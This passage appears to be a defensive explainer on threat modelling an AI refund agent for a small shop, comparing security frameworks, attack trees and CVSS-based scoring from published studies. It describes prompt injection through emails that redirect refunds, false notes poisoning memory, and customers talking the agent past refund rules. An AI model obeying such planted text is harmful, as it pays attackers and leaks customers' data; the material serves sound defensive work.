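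NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning sorts attacks by what the attacker wants, knows and can control. The March 2025 edition lists four goals for attacks on generative AI: making a system unavailable, corrupting its output, obtaining private information and enabling misuse. It also classifies attacks by whether the attacker can query the model, change its training data, alter the model or control material that it reads. OWASP's agentic threat document still refers readers to the 2023 edition.

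In these terms, an attacker who sends an EchoLeak email wants private information and controls only content the model reads. A user attempting a jailbreak typically wants to misuse the model and can query it directly. These distinctions help when comparing success rates, because attackers who knew how MELON worked got past it more often. A published rate therefore means little without a description of the attacker.

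### Three attacks in nine schemes

The table below classifies a hijacked session, a wrongly linked account like the one in BodySnatcher, and an injected email that steals data. Sotiropoulos and colleagues place EchoLeak under ASI01. Most of the other placements are inferences from the frameworks' definitions, and another reviewer might choose differently.

| Framework | Hijacked session | Linked account | Injected email | Most useful for |
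|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Spoofing, tampering | Spoofing, elevation of privilege | Spoofing, tampering, disclosure, elevation of privilege | Reviewing a design |
| STRIDE-AI | No entry | No entry | Elevation of privilege | Adding threats to the model and its training data |
| MATA | No specific entry | API abuse | Prompt injection, persistent world corruption | Deciding what the model may reach |
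| MAESTRO | Agent frameworks | Security and compliance | Data operations, foundation model, agent frameworks | Large systems with several owners |
| OWASP agentic threats | T9 (identity spoofing), T16 | T3 (privilege compromise), T9 | T2, T6 | A detailed check of an agent |
| OWASP agentic Top 10 | Closest to ASI03 and ASI07 | ASI03 | ASI01, ASI02 | A first check, or a briefing for managers |
| OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026) | No entry | Excessive agency | Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure | Any application with a language model |
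| MITRE ATLAS | Mostly covered by ATT&CK | Valid accounts | Indirect prompt injection, exfiltration | Investigations and attack tests |
| NIST taxonomy | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Indirect prompt injection | Describing the attacker in a test |

Session hijacking fits poorly into most AI security frameworks because the failure is in session handling, not the model. A team that worked only from the LLM Top 10 could approve a server that uses memory addresses as session identifiers. STRIDE has the opposite weakness, since a team using it without experience of language models could overlook the risk of passing emails into the model's context window.

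The shop should therefore start with STRIDE and its own diagram, and treat the model as a possible attacker when it reaches the model in the diagram. It can then check for omissions using the agentic Top 10 and the LLM Top 10. ATLAS is useful for planning an attack test or investigating an incident, and the NIST taxonomy is useful for reading a vendor's test results.

Using several frameworks can make one problem look like many. If the shop enters the injected email separately under each label, its list of risks will contain a dozen items that all require the same check on outgoing messages. A better list gives each attack one row, with the framework codes beside it.

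None of the nine has a specific entry for a customer who lies about a cracked kettle. The shop's staff know this kind of fraud from years of handling returns, so at least one of them should be present when the team draws up its list.

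## What does a threat model of one agent look like?

A threat model of the shop's agent can fit on a few pages. Suppose the shop reviews the agent before connecting the courier's parcel tracking tool. So far, the agent can read chats and emails, look up orders, keep notes on each customer, issue refunds and send replies. The shop's ratings and figures are invented for this example.

### Scope and assumptions

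The review covers everything between a customer's message and the resulting reply or payment. It leaves out the bank's own systems and the model's training, because the shop can't change them. The team also writes down four assumptions:

- The bank makes the payments the shop requests and no others.
- The clerks are honest, though they make mistakes.
- The model's provider announces any change to the model.
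- Anyone who can get text to the model can get it to make any tool call available to it.

The last assumption is pessimistic so that the team doesn't have to argue about which wordings would work. The assumption about the provider could fail unnoticed, so the team names a person to check it each month.

### The data-flow diagram in words

The diagram has three external entities (people who write in, clerks and the bank) and three processes (the application, the model and the refund function). It also has two data stores, which are the order database and the agent's notes. Eight flows connect them:

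1. People who write in exchange chat messages and emails with the application.
2. The application sends the context window to the model and gets back a reply or a tool call.
3. The application looks up orders in the database.
4. The application saves notes and reads them back later.
5. The application passes refund calls to the refund function.
6. The refund function looks up the order in the database.
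7. The refund function asks a clerk to approve any refund above 100 dollars.
8. The refund function sends the payment to the bank.

The team can already see that the diagram has no store for logs. If a refund went to the wrong person, nobody could find out what the model had read. Moia and colleagues say that missing logs are not a threat in themselves but can leave an attack undiscovered. The team adds a log of every context window and tool call, and protects it like the order database because it will contain customers' messages.

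### Threats at each boundary

Data crosses a trust boundary at seven points.

| Boundary | What crosses it | Main threat | Control in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser to application | Chat messages and a session identifier | A thief uses a customer's account (spoofing) | Sign-in and random identifiers |
| Inbox to context window | Emails from anyone | An email redirects the agent (tampering) | A tool-role label and a filter |
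| Model output to refund function | Refund calls | The agent issues a refund that breaks the rules (elevation of privilege) | Approval above 100 dollars |
| Application to order database | Order numbers and customer records | The agent reveals another customer's order (information disclosure) | A sentence in the system prompt |
| Notes to context window | Notes from earlier conversations | A false note changes a later decision (tampering) | None |
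| Refund function to clerk | Requests for approval | A misleading summary persuades the clerk (tampering) | Staff training |
| Refund function to bank | Payments and a credential | A thief uses the credential (spoofing) | The credential never enters the context window |

Two of these controls are weaker than they look. The agent's access token opens every customer's orders, and the only safeguard keeping the model to one account is an instruction in the system prompt. The refund function accepts any payee account the model supplies. The shop allowed this for customers whose cards had expired, without considering that the model could also take an account from an email.

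### Ratings, decisions and tests

To decide what to fix first, the team uses the scoring method from *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026), which rates each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiplies the two. A likelihood of 1 means the attack needs an insider or rare conditions, and 5 means it is trivial or has already happened in practice. The paper's impact scale measures harm to patients, so the shop writes its own, where 1 is a loss equal to the price of an order, 3 is serious harm to one customer or a loss of several thousand dollars, and 5 is a loss that could close the business.

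| Threat | Likelihood × impact | Decision | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email gets a refund paid to a stranger | 4 × 3 = 12 | Pay refunds only to the original card | Call the refund function with another account |
| The agent reveals another customer's order | 3 × 4 = 12 | Take the account from the sign-in, and email details only to the address on the order | Request one test customer's order while signed in as another |
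| A false note changes a later refund | 3 × 3 = 9 | Save no notes while the agent reads email | Compare the notes before and after a batch of hostile emails |
| A thief uses a customer's account | 3 × 3 = 9 | Require a fresh sign-in before a refund | Present a copied session identifier from a second device |
| A customer talks the agent past the refund rules | 4 × 2 = 8 | Check dates and amounts in the refund function | Request a refund on day 31 |
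| A clerk approves a false refund | 2 × 3 = 6 | Take the facts on the approval screen from the database | Mix false requests with real ones and count the approvals |
| A thief uses the bank credential | 1 × 5 = 5 | Agree a daily limit with the bank | Try to exceed the limit in the bank's test system |
| A customer lies about a cracked kettle | 5 × 1 = 5 | Accept the risk | Check each month for customers with many claims |

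The products help prioritize the work but hide some differences. A stolen bank credential and a lie about a kettle both score 5, although the first could close the shop and the second happens every week. The team should therefore discuss any threat with an impact of 5, wherever it ranks.

Paying only the original card also means that customers with expired cards now have to wait for a clerk. The shop accepts this delay because it affects few customers.

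Testing ordinary code takes much less work than testing a model. A few calls can show that the refund function rejects a different account, but a model that resists one hostile email may follow the instructions in the next one.

### An attack tree for a false refund

The boundary table lists each threat separately, but an attacker usually needs several things to go wrong. An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath. The attacker needs only one of the branches below an OR node, but all of the branches below an AND node.

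The tree for a false refund, before the shop makes any changes, has three main branches:

- **The shop pays a false refund (OR)**
  - A dishonest customer persuades the agent (AND)
    - The customer has a real order
    - The model agrees to break a refund rule
    - The refund function doesn't check that rule
  - A planted email redirects the agent (AND)
    - The agent reads the email
    - The model obeys it
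    - The refund function accepts the attacker's account as payee
  - An attacker uses another customer's account (AND)
    - The attacker gets in (OR)
      - With a stolen password
      - With a stolen session identifier
      - Through a faulty account link
    - The model passes on an ordinary refund request
    - The refund function accepts the attacker's account as payee

The shop can block an AND node by preventing any one of the conditions below it, but it has to prevent all of them to block an OR node. Stronger passwords, for example, don't stop an attacker who has stolen a session identifier.

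In two of the three main branches, the refund goes to the attacker's account. Paying refunds only to the original card therefore blocks both the planted email attack and the use of another customer's account, as long as the attacker can't change the card on record. It doesn't stop a dishonest customer, whose own card is the original one, so for that branch the refund function has to check each request against the rules.

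### Numbers on the email branch

Suppose 1,000 malicious emails arrive in a year. The agent reads 90% of them, and the model obeys 2% of those it reads. Before the shop makes any changes, the expected number of false refunds is

$$1{,}000 \times 0.90 \times 0.02 = 18$$

| Defence | Emails obeyed | Refunds to the attacker | Possible refunds to real customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 18 | 18 | 0 |
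| A filter that halves obedience | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Payment only to the original card | 18 | 0 | Up to 18 |
| Both | 9 | 0 | Up to 9 |

Under the card rule, the refund function ignores the attacker's account and refunds the card used for the order named in the email. A real customer may then get a refund she never requested. The shop still loses money, but it knows who has it, and the attacker gains nothing by continuing. An attacker who names his own order would be paid, but he is then a dishonest customer, and the checks on dates and amounts apply to him.

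The filter's value depends on an estimate that could easily be wrong. If attackers improve their wording and the model obeys 10% of emails instead of 2%, the expected number rises to 90 without a filter and 45 with one. Under the card rule, there are still no refunds to a stranger's account.

The average of 18 may also be misleading. If all 1,000 emails use the same wording, the model may follow nearly all of them or nearly none. A 2% chance of 900 false refunds also averages 18, but a year with 900 would be much worse for the shop than a year with 18. A daily limit on total refunds would protect against such a year, though it would hardly change the result in an ordinary one.

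### A published review of a healthcare assistant

Nagaraja and Bahsi reviewed a model of an assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians, looks up health records and uses outside tools such as translators. They drew eight security boundaries: user, healthcare platform, external resources, orchestrator, model interaction, external communication, model management and data logging. The orchestrator plans tasks and calls tools, much like the shop's application. The shop has no boundary for model management because it uses its model as supplied, while a hospital may train its model further on its own records.

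They treated data that crosses a boundary as a possible attack route and assumed that data within a boundary was secure. The shop shouldn't copy that assumption, because a false note can pass between two parts of the same application. Their attack trees also include poisoned memory inside the orchestrator.

Nagaraja and Bahsi gave these ratings for attacks that interfere with medical care:

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
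|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication advice | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's information affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

They based each likelihood mainly on the most feasible route, which makes sense because an attacker can choose the route. For misdiagnosis, that route was direct prompt injection, which needs neither medical knowledge nor special access. But the ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they plan to ask clinicians and security practitioners to check them. A clinician might object to the lowest score, since advice based on another patient's allergies could be fatal.

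### Scoring the defences

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) adds defences to the trees and replaces the likelihood ratings with scores from CVSS, the standard severity system for software flaws. In version 3.1 of CVSS, the ease of an attack is

$$E = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

The four factors are where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires, and whether a user has to act. Each has a few permitted values. An attack over the network with low complexity, no privileges and no user action gets the maximum of 3.89. Nagaraja and Bahsi add 3.60 for the harm done if the attacker reaches the goal, which gives 7.5 out of 10 after rounding up.

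An OR node gets the highest score among its branches, because an attacker will choose the easiest one. An AND node gets the lowest, because the hardest step limits the attack. A "sequential AND" node is used for steps that have to happen in order, such as gaining control of what reaches the model and then injecting a prompt.

They then compared defences against prompt injection and rated the cost of each from 1 to 4:

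| Defences | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | – |
| Secure one of the five routes to the model | 6.5 | 3 |
| Secure all five routes | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Add guardrails to the prompts only | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Secure all five routes and require human approval | 5.3 | 2–4 |

The five routes are a hijacked account, a hijacked computer, a malicious user, a stolen key and an intercepted connection. The shop has another, an inbox that has to accept email from strangers. It can't close that route, so it needs to rely more on limiting what happens after the model reads an email.

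Human approval doesn't lower the score in the last row because a different step already sets the minimum. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this an advantage because it discourages spending on controls that add nothing. But taking the minimum doesn't account for how obstacles combine. In the shop's calculation, a filter that makes the agent obey half as often also halves the false refunds, however many emails the agent reads. An approval step that catches most harmful actions would also reduce harm, even if it left the CVSS score unchanged.

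Another weakness of the method is that it treats an injection as complex when at least half of the routes to the model are complex. In the paper's own example, hardening one of two routes lowers the injection's score, although an attacker could still take the easy route. At the shop, a stronger customer sign-in could lower the calculated risk from a stranger's email, even though the email never passes through the sign-in.

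The score for guardrails also rests on Nagaraja and Bahsi's assumption that measures such as separating instructions from data raise the attack's complexity from low to high. They didn't test this on a model, and adaptive attackers have beaten a similar measure, Spotlighting. The drop from 7.5 to 5.9 therefore applies only if such guardrails work.

The trees are more useful than the decimals because they can show a team where several attacks depend on the same weakness. For example, the false refunds depend on the choice of payee.

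### The same threat in different systems

Moia and colleagues' systematic review was broader. It drew on 198 publications about attacks and defences, then modelled four ways of developing or using a language model. For each risk, it listed the STRIDE categories, a CVSS score, the attacker's method and possible defences.

Their comparison shows why the shop can't copy a score from someone else's review. Impersonating a chatbot's user scores 6.4 when the model runs on an external server but 5.0 when it runs on the user's device. An attacker needs physical access or malware to get into the device, while anyone can try to reach a server remotely.

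The scores also depend on the scoring method. Moia and colleagues rated their full list of threats with both CVSS and OWASP's Risk Rating method. Six threats were critical under OWASP's method and none under CVSS. They warn that both methods involve subjective choices, and they describe their scores as references rather than exact measurements. They also left out business impact, which varies between companies. The shop would need to add it, because leaked kettle orders and leaked medical orders could get the same technical score.

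Some of the inconsistencies are harder to excuse. For example, the review says that stealing a user's key to run up charges scores higher in one scenario than in the general list because the attacker needs fewer privileges, but its tables show 4.8 for the scenario and 6.9 for the general list. Anyone reusing a published score should recalculate it from the individual choices behind it, which the review provides in its general list.

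### What a severity score leaves out

CVSS works well for a missing permission check. Once an attacker knows how to read another customer's order, the method keeps working until the shop fixes the code. This fits the CVSS definition of low attack complexity, in which the attacker can expect repeatable success.

An injected email may fail 49 times and work on the fiftieth. Both complexity ratings seem defensible for this attack: high because success depends on something outside the attacker's control, and low because the attacker can easily keep sending emails until one works. With the healthcare study's other settings, changing the rating from high to low raises the score from 5.9 to 7.5, and the shop can't tell from either score how often the attack works.

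CVSS also does little to distinguish between attacks on models. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) had three language models rate 56 attacks with CVSS and three other systems, averaged the results and checked the models' reasoning themselves. The scores varied little between attacks, but averaging may have removed some real differences, so this is only moderate evidence against the scoring systems.

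Nagaraja and Bahsi argue that scoring whole attack paths solves the problem. Their results give limited support, because 13 of the 15 branches they scored received the same score, 7.5. They explain that they chose serious attacks on systems without defences, and that the scores differ once they add controls. This approach is reasonable for comparing defences, but it doesn't help a team decide which of the 13 branches to work on first.

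OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) project is one attempt to address these problems. It starts from a CVSS score and adds factors that matter for agents, such as how independently they act, which tools they can use and how much their behaviour varies. These factors should help distinguish a chatbot that can only talk from one that can issue refunds. But a rating for variable behaviour is still a judgement and can't replace a measured success rate.

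The shop can record the two kinds of evidence separately. It records a CVSS score for flaws in ordinary code. For the model's behaviour, it records the number of attacks attempted, the number that succeeded, the model tested, the date, and whether the attackers could adapt.

### When to review it again

OWASP describes threat modelling as an ongoing process that changes with the system. With only a yearly review, a newly connected tool could go unreviewed for months, so the shop should also review the threat model after certain changes.

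A new tool is the clearest case. The courier's parcel tracking tool adds an external entity and a data flow to the diagram, so the team has five more STRIDE questions to answer. The team also has to consider what the agent can do by combining the new tool with the old ones. For example, it could look up a customer's address in the order database and put it in a tracking request.

A new data source needs a security review even if the agent can only read it. If the shop lets the agent search product reviews, anyone who can post a review can put text in its context window. The attack tree then needs a branch for planted reviews, and the email filter won't protect against them.

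Replacing the model leaves the diagram unchanged but makes every measured success rate out of date. The shop should repeat the tests with hostile emails after any change to the model, even a small update from the provider. The test of the card rule still holds because the refund function hasn't changed. Further training on the shop's own data calls for a fuller review. Nagaraja and Bahsi assumed in their earlier threat model that nobody would train the model further, and when they dropped that assumption, they had to consider attacks on the training data.

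Defences can also change which threat matters most. Nagaraja and Bahsi point out that if a team makes prompt injection harder, a less likely route such as a hijacked session may become the easiest one left. The shop should therefore redo its ratings after a major fix.

A new memory feature can change who can affect whom. The agent currently keeps separate notes for each customer. If the shop lets the agent draw general lessons from past cases, a false claim in one customer's chat could influence refunds for everyone. The rule against saving notes from emails wouldn't prevent this, because the claim came through the chat. To test for this, the team would have to plant a false policy in a conversation on one account and check whether the agent applies it in a conversation on another.
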